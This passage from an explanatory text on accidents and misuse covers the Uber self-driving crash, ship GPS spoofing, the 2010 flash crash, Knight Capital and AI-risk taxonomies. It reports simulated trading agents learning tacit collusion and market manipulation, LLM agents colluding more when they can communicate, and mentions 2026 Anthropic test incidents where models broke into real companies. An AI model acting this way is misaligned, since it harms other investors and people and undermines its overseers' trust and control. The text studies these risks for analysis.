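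When the system finally detected the danger, another design decision delayed its response. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the system could check the hazard and the opercould take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the pause began. If a collision was still unavoidable after the pause, the system would sound a warning and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

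The system also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at 43 mph, roughly 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping at that limit takes about 27 metres, even if the brakes work instantly. When the system first classified the woman as a bicycle, 1.4 seconds earlier, the car was about 50 metres away and, by the same rough calculation, could have stopped in time without exceeding the limit. Detecting that something was moving into the car's lane would have been enough, even if the classification was wrong.

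Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the death, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought the two systems were incompatible, because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by giving her time to get past. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. These results may be somewhat optimistic, since Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

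People had decided to discard the record of movement, delay the braking and turn off Volvo's system. These decisions suggest that a learned model was not the main problem, although systems like this rely on machine learning for much of their ability to recognize objects, and the classifications kept changing. Like the delivery robot with no flower beds in its model, the car did not predict that a person would walk into its lane, although it had been tracking her for several seconds.

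### The operator as a safeguard

Uber relied on the operator to deal with the system's mistakes. Records showed that she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone's location for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her last long look down lasted from about six seconds to about one second before the crash.

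The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In the car's video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much farther than the video suggested.

As on the *Royal Majesty*, experience had given people reasons to relax. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the automated system driving, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. The investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency". They named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. They also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's unsafe crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's limited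 oversight of testing.

Uber made inattention more dangerous by relying on one operator in each car, where it had previously used two. It could check recordings of operators' behaviour but rarely did. After the crash, it brought back the second operator, started monitoring attention in real time and let Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own system. It also changed the software to keep an object's movement history when the object's classification changed. These changes are more reliable than telling operators to concentrate because they allow for operators looking away.

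The car was better protected against errors in its own position. It used GPS only to find its location when automated driving began, then compared what its sensors detected with a detailed map of the route. A loose GPS antenna could have caused trouble at the start, but it could not have sent the car gradually off course as it did the *Royal Majesty*.

### Jamming and spoofing

People can also interfere with a ship's satellite navigation from a distance. Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so a receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with false ones. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transmitter sends a counterfeit signal that is stronger than the real one. The receiver keeps working but calculates a false position. Civilian GPS signals are vulnerable to spoofing because they usually have no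 encryption or authentication.

Large ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so spoofing often shows up in public tracking data. On 10 May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground off Jeddah in the Red Sea. Beforehand, its AIS position jumped large distances, at one point to about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The ship was stuck for more than five weeks, and Raymaker and colleagues put the cost in the millions of dollars.

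Several independent analyses blamed deliberate interference, but the shipping company MSC has not publicly confirmed this, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. (GNSS means satellite navigation systems such as GPS.) The tracking data are good evidence that the ship had a false position, but weaker evidence of how that led to the grounding, because they don't show what the officers saw or did. Any officer would know that a position 80 km inland was wrong, but could not work out the ship's true position from that alone. A false position a few hundred metres from the true one might be more dangerous because it would look plausible.

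Official bodies were warning about interference across the region at the time. The European Union's naval reporting centre, MSCIO, wrote in its *Atalanta Weekly Report* (2025) that captains had reported effects on GPS, AIS and electronic charts. It advised ships in affected areas to consider navigating without electronics. In June, the UK's maritime reporting centre, UKMTO, received multiple reports of "increasing electronic interference" in and around the Gulf, according to Argus Media.

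Raymaker and colleagues measured the problem worldwide, using AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They found 31 places where many ships repeatedly reported impossible movements, and strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22 of them. Some were near conflicts, such as in the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean, while others were in less expected places, including the Gulf of Mexico and around the Canary Islands. The list also included the Red Sea, where the same spoofing pattern appeared in January 2025 at the spot where the *MSC Antonia* ran aground months later.

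### Telling a fault from an attack

If someone had jammed the *Royal Majesty*'s signals or deliberately pulled out the cable, the receiver would still have switched to dead reckoning, and the autopilot would have followed the same wrong positions. If someone had spoofed the signals, the receiver would not have displayed "DR", because it would still have been receiving what appeared to be satellite signals, but the autopilot would still have steered by whatever position it was given. Investigators therefore have to look beyond the navigation system to find out whether a grounding was an accident or misuse.

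Investigators could examine the *Royal Majesty*'s antenna cable, and found that it had separated at the antenna. Tests confirmed that this made the receiver send dead-reckoning positions. The crew had left the cable exposed on the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it, and had painted it at least twice. The NTSB could not determine why the cable separated, but found nothing to suggest that anyone had wanted the ship to run aground, so the case for an accident depends partly on the absence of evidence for anything else.

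Data from other ships are more useful when the source of the problem is outside the ship. A loose cable affects one ship, while a powerful spoofing transmitter affects many ships in the same area. Raymaker and colleagues base their method on this difference. They predict each ship's position from its recent speed and direction, then flag a reported position if it is more than 5 km from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots or is on land. A ship counts as having an anomaly if it shows such errors for at least 70% of a 30-minute period. They then check whether other ships in the area had similar anomalies at the same time. If only one ship did, its equipment may be faulty or its crew may be broadcasting a false position on purpose.

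This method works best for large, obvious errors. It would have missed the *Royal Majesty*'s error even if the ship had carried AIS, because its reported positions moved smoothly along the planned route at a normal speed. A skilled attacker who shifted a single ship's position just as gradually might also escape detection. Investigators would then need to examine the receiver, the antenna and any recordings of the signals.

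Even clear evidence of outside interference doesn't show that anyone intended harm. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported losing GPS within an hour. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes tracking data that looked like spoofing, including a container ship that appeared to exceed 100 knots. Aircraft and monitoring stations on land also detected problems, so a fault on one ship could not explain them. Six days later, the local harbour safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause. One had been scheduled for a nearby sea range, and the US Coast Guard publishes schedules of such tests for mariners. All the ships reached port safely. If one had run aground, its position data would have looked the same as in an attack, and investigators would have had to check the test schedule to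 see that it was probably an accident.

Investigators also have to show that the interference caused the harm. On 17 June 2025, the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided in the Gulf of Oman and caught fire. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reported active GPS interference in the area at the time, and Lloyd's List noted some interference with *Front Eagle*'s AIS. But *Front Eagle*'s owner, Frontline, called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the regional conflict. According to Al Shouk (2025), the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry said early findings pointed to a "navigational misjudgment" by one of the vessels.

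Neither statement is conclusive, because Frontline had an interest in the outcome and spoke before a full investigation, and the ministry's findings were preliminary. A false position could also have caused a misjudgment. It would help to know what positions each ship's bridge displayed, whether they matched radar, and what the officers were looking at when they turned. Interference in the area makes spoofing a plausible cause of the collision, but a crew can also make an ordinary steering mistake during GPS jamming.

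For the *MSC Antonia*, the evidence of outside interference is stronger, but the purpose of the interference is harder to establish. Someone might have wanted to run ships aground, or might have been trying to confuse drones or missiles, with the grounding as a side effect. The false positions alone can't distinguish these aims, but the transmitter operators' orders could, as could evidence that they had adjusted the signals to steer particular ships towards a shoal. If the operators knew that ships were getting into danger and kept transmitting, they could be reckless even if they never wanted a ship to run aground.

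## Market crashes: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Official investigators traced the collapse mainly to an honest sale by a large investor. A trader in London was also posting fake orders that day, a practice known as "spoofing", and people still disagree about how much those orders mattered. The programs at the centre of the crash followed fixed rules that people had written, as did the software that cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Researchers have since begun to study trading programs that learn, mostly in simulated markets.

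### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The flash crash started in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which was then a little above 1,000. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because the seller makes money when shares fall.

Traders post orders electronically, and unmatched orders wait in an "order book". A large sale hardly moves the price if many buyers are waiting near the current price. If few are, the seller has to accept lower and lower offers.

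Economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 pm Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The main official account is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff wrote jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote its timeline at length:

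| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling, and at first fast traders and longer-term buyers take the contracts |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts while the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds |
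| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The fall spread to shares because some traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares to profit from the price difference. Many small investors also had stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a share falls to a set price. These orders added to the selling when there were few buyers. The Dow Jones index of leading shares dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes before recovering, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

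The five-second pause was also automatic. The exchange had designed it to start when a chain of stop orders would otherwise move the E-mini by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could post, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. Five seconds gave people little time to work out what was happening, but prices stopped falling.

### The selling rule

The fund company could have sold the contracts in one block, handed the job to a broker or had someone manage the sale personally, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out. It chose a program with one rule:

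contracts to sell this minute = 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute

The program sold without regard to price or how long the sale took. Tying sales to volume can make sense because a busy market can usually absorb more than a quiet one, but volume includes repeated trades of the same contract.

Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute. The program sells 9% of that number, or 900. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade very quickly and avoid building up large holdings, buy these contracts and trade them among themselves. If this raises volume to 30,000, the program sells 2,700 in the next minute, even though no new buyer wants to keep the contracts. These figures are invented, but the real program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. That is also about 2,700 a minute, which at 9% implies an average volume of about 30,000 a minute.

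A simple model shows when this feedback becomes dangerous. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times before it reaches someone who keeps it:

volume this minute = 10,000 + *n* × 0.09 × volume in the previous minute

If *n* is 6, volume levels off at about 21,700 contracts a minute, and the program sells about 1,960 of them. If *n* is 12, volume keeps growing until other traders withdraw or the program has nothing left to sell. The company couldn't have discovered this by testing the program alone, because *n* depends on what other traders do.

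Like the line relays in the 2003 blackout, the program contributed to an accident while working as its users specified. It was an instrument in the sense used earlier, since it responded to volume and would have followed the same rule whatever its sales did to the price. The company wanted a hedge, and nothing in the official account suggests that it wanted a crash. A price limit might have helped, such as an instruction to stop selling if the E-mini fell 2% in five minutes.

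The program's selling can't explain the crash by itself. FOW reports that regulators' early inquiries singled out a firm that only sold E-minis between 2:32 and 2:51, presumably the fund company. If so, the program sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was recovering. By then, enough buyers had returned to absorb them.

### What the fast traders did

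George Dvorsky's io9 article, like many popular accounts, centred on high-frequency trading. Kirilenko and colleagues checked whether high-frequency traders had done anything unusual, using records of E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May that identified the accounts on each side. They picked out accounts that traded through the day without building up large holdings, and called the most active High Frequency Traders and the slower ones Market Makers. They classified accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash, so an account that behaved differently on 6 May would stay in its group.

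High Frequency Traders tended to buy during seconds when the price was rising and sell during seconds when it was falling. In the days before the crash, the price also tended to rise in the second after they bought and stay higher for the next 20 seconds, as though they were reacting slightly sooner than everyone else. This relationship between their trading and the price didn't change during the crash. Market Makers normally bought as the price fell and sold as it rose, but their pattern changed during the crash. Both groups bought some contracts as the price fell, but their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000, compared with the 75,000 for sale.

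The fast programs therefore seem to have traded as they did every day. They could never have absorbed a sale of this size. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a theory by Huang and Wang that intermediaries keep their capacity small because it costs money to be ready to trade at all times, so a large enough sale can crash a market without any bad news.

Their study is not independent of the official report. The report's account of the E-mini market drew partly on an early version of the study, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The data company Nanex disputed the official account, arguing that the large seller never posted orders that would trade immediately, which push the price down more directly than orders that wait for a buyer. But a separate study of the sale by Menkveld and Yueshen supports the official account on this point. It found that about half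 of the selling program's orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

### Sarao's fake orders

In 2015, US authorities charged the London trader Navinder Sarao over another program that was running on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. The program posted large orders to sell E-minis and cancelled them before anyone could accept them. US law defines spoofing as placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled.

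Spoofing works because traders can see how many contracts are on offer at prices near the last trade, but not who posted the orders. Suppose the last trade was at 1,100, and a spoofer posts orders to sell 2,000 contracts at slightly higher prices. There now appear to be many sellers, so other traders, or their programs, lower their own prices. The spoofer buys at 1,099.50, cancels the fake orders and sells when the price recovers. If somebody accepts the fake orders first, the spoofer has to sell those contracts, so Sarao's program kept moving the orders away from the current price.

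The US government claimed that these orders contributed to the crash by worsening the imbalance between sellers and buyers. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined the whole order book, including orders that never led to a trade. They call it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash, and find that the data are consistent with the official explanation of a large, badly designed sale in a nervous market.

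These positions are closer than they sound, because something can contribute to a crash without being enough to cause it. Sarao's guilty plea doesn't settle his role in the crash, since spoofing is a crime whether or not prices collapse. By the government's account, he switched the program off about five minutes before the E-mini hit its low. He had also spoofed on many days without a crash, whereas the fund company's sale produced the largest daily change in any trader's E-mini position that year. This makes the sale the better explanation for why the crash happened that day. Still, the fake orders may have driven away some of the buyers that the sale needed. Estimating how many would require simulating the afternoon without Sarao, and the result would depend on assumptions about how everyone else would have traded.

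If the government is right, the same losses involve both accident and misuse. Sarao presumably wanted small price movements to trade on, and the fund company wanted a hedge, so nobody intended a crash. An investor whose stop-loss order sold shares for 60% less than their earlier price therefore suffered an accident. But Sarao was deliberately deceiving other traders, and if this helped cause the crash, misuse was also a cause of the investor's loss. Even if Aldrich and colleagues are right about the crash, traders who lost money directly by trusting the fake orders were victims of misuse. Chilton said there was "no one culprit", and much of the damage came from the interaction of many programs, so the crash is also an example of structural risk.

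### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital's losses on 1 August 2012 had a much simpler cause, a software failure. The US broker handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. The SEC describes the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

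The mistake had been years in the making:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for retail investors. A marker in each order would activate this code, and Knight reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg.
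4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Knight didn't require anyone to check.

Seven servers handled the orders correctly when the scheme opened on 1 August, but the marker activated Power Peg on the eighth. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time, it should have stopped after ten purchases, but the eighth server kept buying.

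SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in some stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in others. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Knight's trading also moved prices, so other investors gained or lost money. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made up more than half of the trading during the 45 minutes.

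Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 am, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not review them, and nobody acted on them. The result was similar at FirstEnergy in 2003, where operators received no alarm at all.

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as trading started. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders. The main risk-monitoring screen didn't show the limits or sound an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which caused orders with the marker to activate Power Peg on those servers too.

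The SEC said that a written rule requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented Knight's failure. It also criticized Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a check would probably have caught the fault within seconds. It would not have caught the fund company's program in 2010, because that program was selling the number of contracts its users had ordered. To prevent that crash, a control would have needed to monitor the market's response as well as the program's output.

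Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011. Staff left test data in a system after a weekend exercise, and the system used the data to quote prices on Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could also send bad orders.

### Programs that learn to hold back

Neither the fund company's program nor Knight's router could change its own rules, but programs that use reinforcement learning can learn how to trade from their own results. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several such programs compete.

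Their market has a few speculators who know what an asset is really worth, traders who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore news about the asset's value, and a market maker who sets the price. The speculators profit by buying when the price is too low, but their buying pushes it up. A simplified example with invented figures shows why they might prefer not to compete. Suppose there are two speculators, an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price by $1.

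| A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

If both buy 4,000 shares, neither can earn more by changing only their own order. Both would earn more if they each bought 3,000, but then each would be tempted to buy more, as A does in the last row. Human traders usually need to communicate to keep up this restraint, so regulators look for evidence of communication.

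Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps an estimate of how profitable each size of trade is in each situation. It identifies the situation from the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. After every trade, it updates one estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

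The number α sets the weight of the latest result, and ρ sets how much future profits count. The program usually makes the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often over time.

The programs learned to trade less aggressively and earned more than they would have by competing, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate. When there was little random trading, the last price showed fairly clearly whether they had all held back. The programs traded cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one, so a program that bought too much would move the price too far and face tougher competition in the next round. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and Dou and colleagues call the result collusion through "artificial intelligence".

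With a lot of random trading, the price is too weak a sign of what the other speculators did for this to work. The programs often held back anyway, because they learned in a way that gave bad luck a more lasting effect than good luck. Suppose α is 0.1, future profits don't count, and a program estimates a profit of $16,000 from an aggressive trade and $14,000 from a cautious one. It trades aggressively, but random traders happen to buy at the same time and it loses $40,000. Its estimate for aggressive trading falls to $10,400, so it switches to cautious trades and seldom gets a chance to correct the estimate. If it had made $72,000 instead, the estimate would have risen to $21,600. It would then have kept trading aggressively, and more typical results would have brought the estimate back down.

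Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". Dou said in a Wharton interview, *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, that they had expected the price triggers but were surprised by the collusion in very noisy markets. According to Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, collusion appeared when noise was low or high, but not in between.

Other investors lose in both cases. The market becomes less liquid, so it is harder to trade without moving the price, and prices become a less accurate measure of what assets are worth. In the two-speculator example, the price moves only $6 towards the true value when the speculators hold back, compared with $8 when they compete.

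Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues deny any agreement or intent. This is a fair point about the word. Dou and colleagues accept that the learning bias may not count as collusion by some economists' definitions, but the damage to the market is the same whatever the bias is called.

The two cases also differ on the test of intention described earlier, in which we hold an outcome fixed and see whether the choice would change. A program using a price trigger holds back because trading aggressively now would bring tough competition in the next round. If that competition were coming anyway, the program would do better to trade aggressively now, so in a functional sense it intends to avoid the competition. A program with the learning bias holds back only because it underestimates the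 value of aggressive trading, so it would make the same choice even if tough competition were guaranteed in the next round.

It is unclear how much of this happens in real markets, because researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein argues that results from simulations should carry over well, since algorithms, unlike people, can't react to being in an experiment. But the simulated market is far simpler than a real one, and a program's behaviour can depend heavily on the market it trades in, as the changes under different levels of noise show.

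Earlier research by Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs could also learn to keep shop prices high by punishing rivals that cut theirs, but it was unclear whether such programs learn fast enough to matter. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a more advanced learning method with two simulated firms that could see only market prices and their own profits. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations they learned to punish undercutting enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. A shop that changed its prices daily would need 137 years for that many rounds, but a program trading once a second would need about 14 hours. Frick studied pricing, so trading programs might learn more slowly.

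Programs built on large language models could also collude by talking to each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes simulated auctions in which direct communication made selling agents more likely to collude. This tendency varied between models, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed the agents' behaviour.

### Planning and herding

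In later work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the programs a way to plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) adds trend-followers, investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The simulated programs learned to manipulate the market without communicating. For example, with invented prices, suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $104. The programs all buy until the price reaches $107, the trend-followers push it to $112, and the programs sell to them before it falls back to $104. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) introduces the research to a general audience.

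This is harder to coordinate than holding back. Once the price is far above the true value, each program has an incentive to sell before the others. If a program deviates before there is a large bubble, the others have little chance to punish it. The programs overcame both problems with a more complicated set of price triggers. When there was a lot of trend-following, the programs made prices much less stable.

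The fund company's program in 2010 would have been vulnerable to a similar trick, because it tied its selling rate to trading volume. Other traders could have made it sell faster by trading contracts back and forth, and a planning program might discover this tactic without anyone suggesting it. The person who deployed the planning program might then profit from manipulation without having planned or noticed it.

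Learning programs could also cause a crash without coordinating. Central Banking's *Central banks' AI policies must 'catch up' with times* reports that Tobias Adrian, who heads the International Monetary Fund's work on monetary and capital markets, warned in a blog post on 23 July 2026 that central banks' AI policies were lagging. In the post, republished by interest.co.nz, Adrian writes that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from "many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information". IMF analysis found that some AI-based funds already adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones, which can make price swings larger when many models respond to similar signals.

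Knight's losses came from a coding error, but the 2010 crash did not, so the danger Adrian describes is partly old. Machine learning could add to it by making traders more alike. Markets can work well even when individual traders are naive, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that this depends on their errors being independent. Funds that train similar models on the same data may all make the same mistake at once, as learned controllers on a power grid might. Investigators in 2010 could state the selling program's rule in one sentence, but Adrian warns that after a turbulent period, even expert firms may find it hard to account for what their own AI-based strategies did.

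A trading pause like the one in 2010 might limit the damage from herding by giving buyers time to return, but it would not help against the collusion in Dou and colleagues' first study, where the problem is that prices move too little.

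## Accident and misuse: definitions, methods and borderline cases

An accident is harm that no person intended. Misuse is harm that someone causes by deliberately using, attacking or manipulating a system for a harmful or illegitimate end. The two can overlap because misuse can cause harm that the person didn't intend. If the US government is right about Navinder Sarao's fake orders, the 2010 crash was both an accident and a case of misuse.

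A system fails when it does not do what its designers specified. Accidents and misuse, as defined here, can each happen with or without such a failure.

| | The system failed | The system worked as specified |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped in 2003 | Relays disconnected overloaded lines in the same blackout |
| Misuse | Stuxnet made Iranian centrifuges break | Intruders opened the switches of Ukrainian power companies in 2015 |

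Engineers can repair an alarm program that stops, but a relay that followed its settings or a switch that opened on command has no fault to repair. They have to change the relay's settings or restrict who can use the switch.

### Structural risk

By 2019, people working on AI policy commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, so policymakers look for ways to make an engineer more careful or to stop a malicious user. But often, changing one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

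Suppose ten funds each run a program that sells 300 contracts when the price falls by 1%, and buyers can take only 1,000 contracts before the price collapses. Together the programs sell 3,000. If one fund switches its program off, the others still sell 2,700 and the price still collapses. Seven funds would have to switch theirs off to prevent it. Each has a reason not to, because a fund that keeps its contracts while the others sell loses money. A rule that applied to all ten could prevent the collapse.

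Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways, which some historians think contributed to the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate how much this mattered, but the trains would have been working as their designers intended. Similarly, if AI made nuclear-armed submarines easier to find, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

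Incentives also affect how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that before the Uber crash in Tempe, engineers had turned off emergency braking because an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The NTSB's later report gave technical reasons for switching off Volvo's braking system, so competition is a less certain explanation than Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest. But both explanations could be true, because Uber got Volvo's system to work with its own self-driving system after the crash, and a company under less pressure might have done so earlier.

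Their definition of an accident is narrower than the one used here, because it requires an AI system to behave in an unintended way. It does not cover a relay that disconnects a healthy line by following its owner's settings. If we define accidents by human intent, the relay's action is part of an accident, and we can still ask what structural causes made the accident likely. Misuse can have structural causes too. For example, when voice cloning becomes cheap, more people will be tempted to try fraud.

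### What the system knew

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out a scheme used at Google DeepMind. They chose its four areas because each needs different safeguards, and they say that the areas overlap and don't cover every risk.

| Area | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure |
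| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will, through a short series of outputs | An agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from the interaction of many people, organizations or systems, and changing just one of them would not have prevented it | People gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI |

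This scheme divides accidents by what the machine knew, in a very broad sense of "know". Shah and colleagues count a system as knowing the reason for a harmful output if the reason is present in the system or its training, even if the system could never state it. Suppose an AI system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't said so. The joke is a mistake, because the reason it does harm lies outside the system. If a loan program rejects applicants from a minority group because part of the model lowers their scores, the reason lies inside the system. The rejections therefore count as misalignment, although few people would say that the program intends to discriminate.

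The office heating controller described earlier, which learned to warm only the corner with the sensor, would also count as misaligned, though "knowingly" is a misleading word for what it does. The distinction is still useful in practice because engineers can look for misalignment by examining the model, while finding the other three kinds of risk also requires looking at where and how people use it.

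The two ways of classifying harm can put the same incident in different categories. Anthropic's first explanation of its 2026 test incidents would make them mistakes, but in a later analysis Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned. By the definition based on human intent, the incidents were accidents either way, because nobody at Anthropic wanted the models to break into real companies.

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper because they think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. They argue that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. But they use "severe" to mean enough to significantly harm humanity, and a blackout or a shipwreck would fall far short of this. Their judgement is therefore no reason to worry less about accidents with narrow systems.

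### Expected and intended outcomes

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks, collected from 74 earlier frameworks. Its causal taxonomy classifies each risk by who or what caused it (a human, an AI system or something else), by intent, and by whether it arises before or after deployment. A risk is "intentional" if it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", whether the goal is a human's or an AI system's, and "unintentional" if the outcome is unexpected.

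Expecting an outcome is different from intending it:

| | Expected | Not expected |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Intruders with remote control of a power company's switches cut off its customers | A hacker tries a password with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right and gets in |
| Not intended | A tactical bomber foresees that civilians will die | A fund company's hedge helps to crash the market |

Taken literally, MIT's definition counts everything in the "expected" column as intentional and everything in the other column as unintentional. The lucky hacker is unlikely to cause trouble in practice, since anyone classifying a break-in would call it intentional. Expected side effects are a more serious problem. If a company sells a product that it expects to injure a few customers, the definition counts the injuries as intentional, even though the company may be reckless but doesn't intend them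 in the ordinary sense.

MIT's broader category has some merit, because people who foresee a harm can often prevent it whether or not they want it to happen. But we can't use it to count the people who set out to cause harm.

The schemes differ on how to classify some of the cases discussed so far. The power grid examples involve ordinary automation, so the schemes apply to them only by analogy.

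| Case | By human intent | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | MIT AI Risk Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm program stops | Accident | Accident | Mistake | Unintentional |
| Intruders open a power company's switches | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | Intentional, by humans |
| Ten funds' programs all sell at once | Accident with structural causes | Structure | Structural risk | Unintentional |
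| A delivery robot ruins a flower bed that it can represent | Accident | Accident | Misalignment | Intentional, by the AI |

### How engineers analyse accidents

The distinction between accident and misuse also affects how engineers estimate risk. For accidents, they often use a fault tree, starting with the event they want to prevent, such as a ship losing track of its position, and working backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If two faults must happen together, they multiply the probabilities. If either fault is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when both are small.

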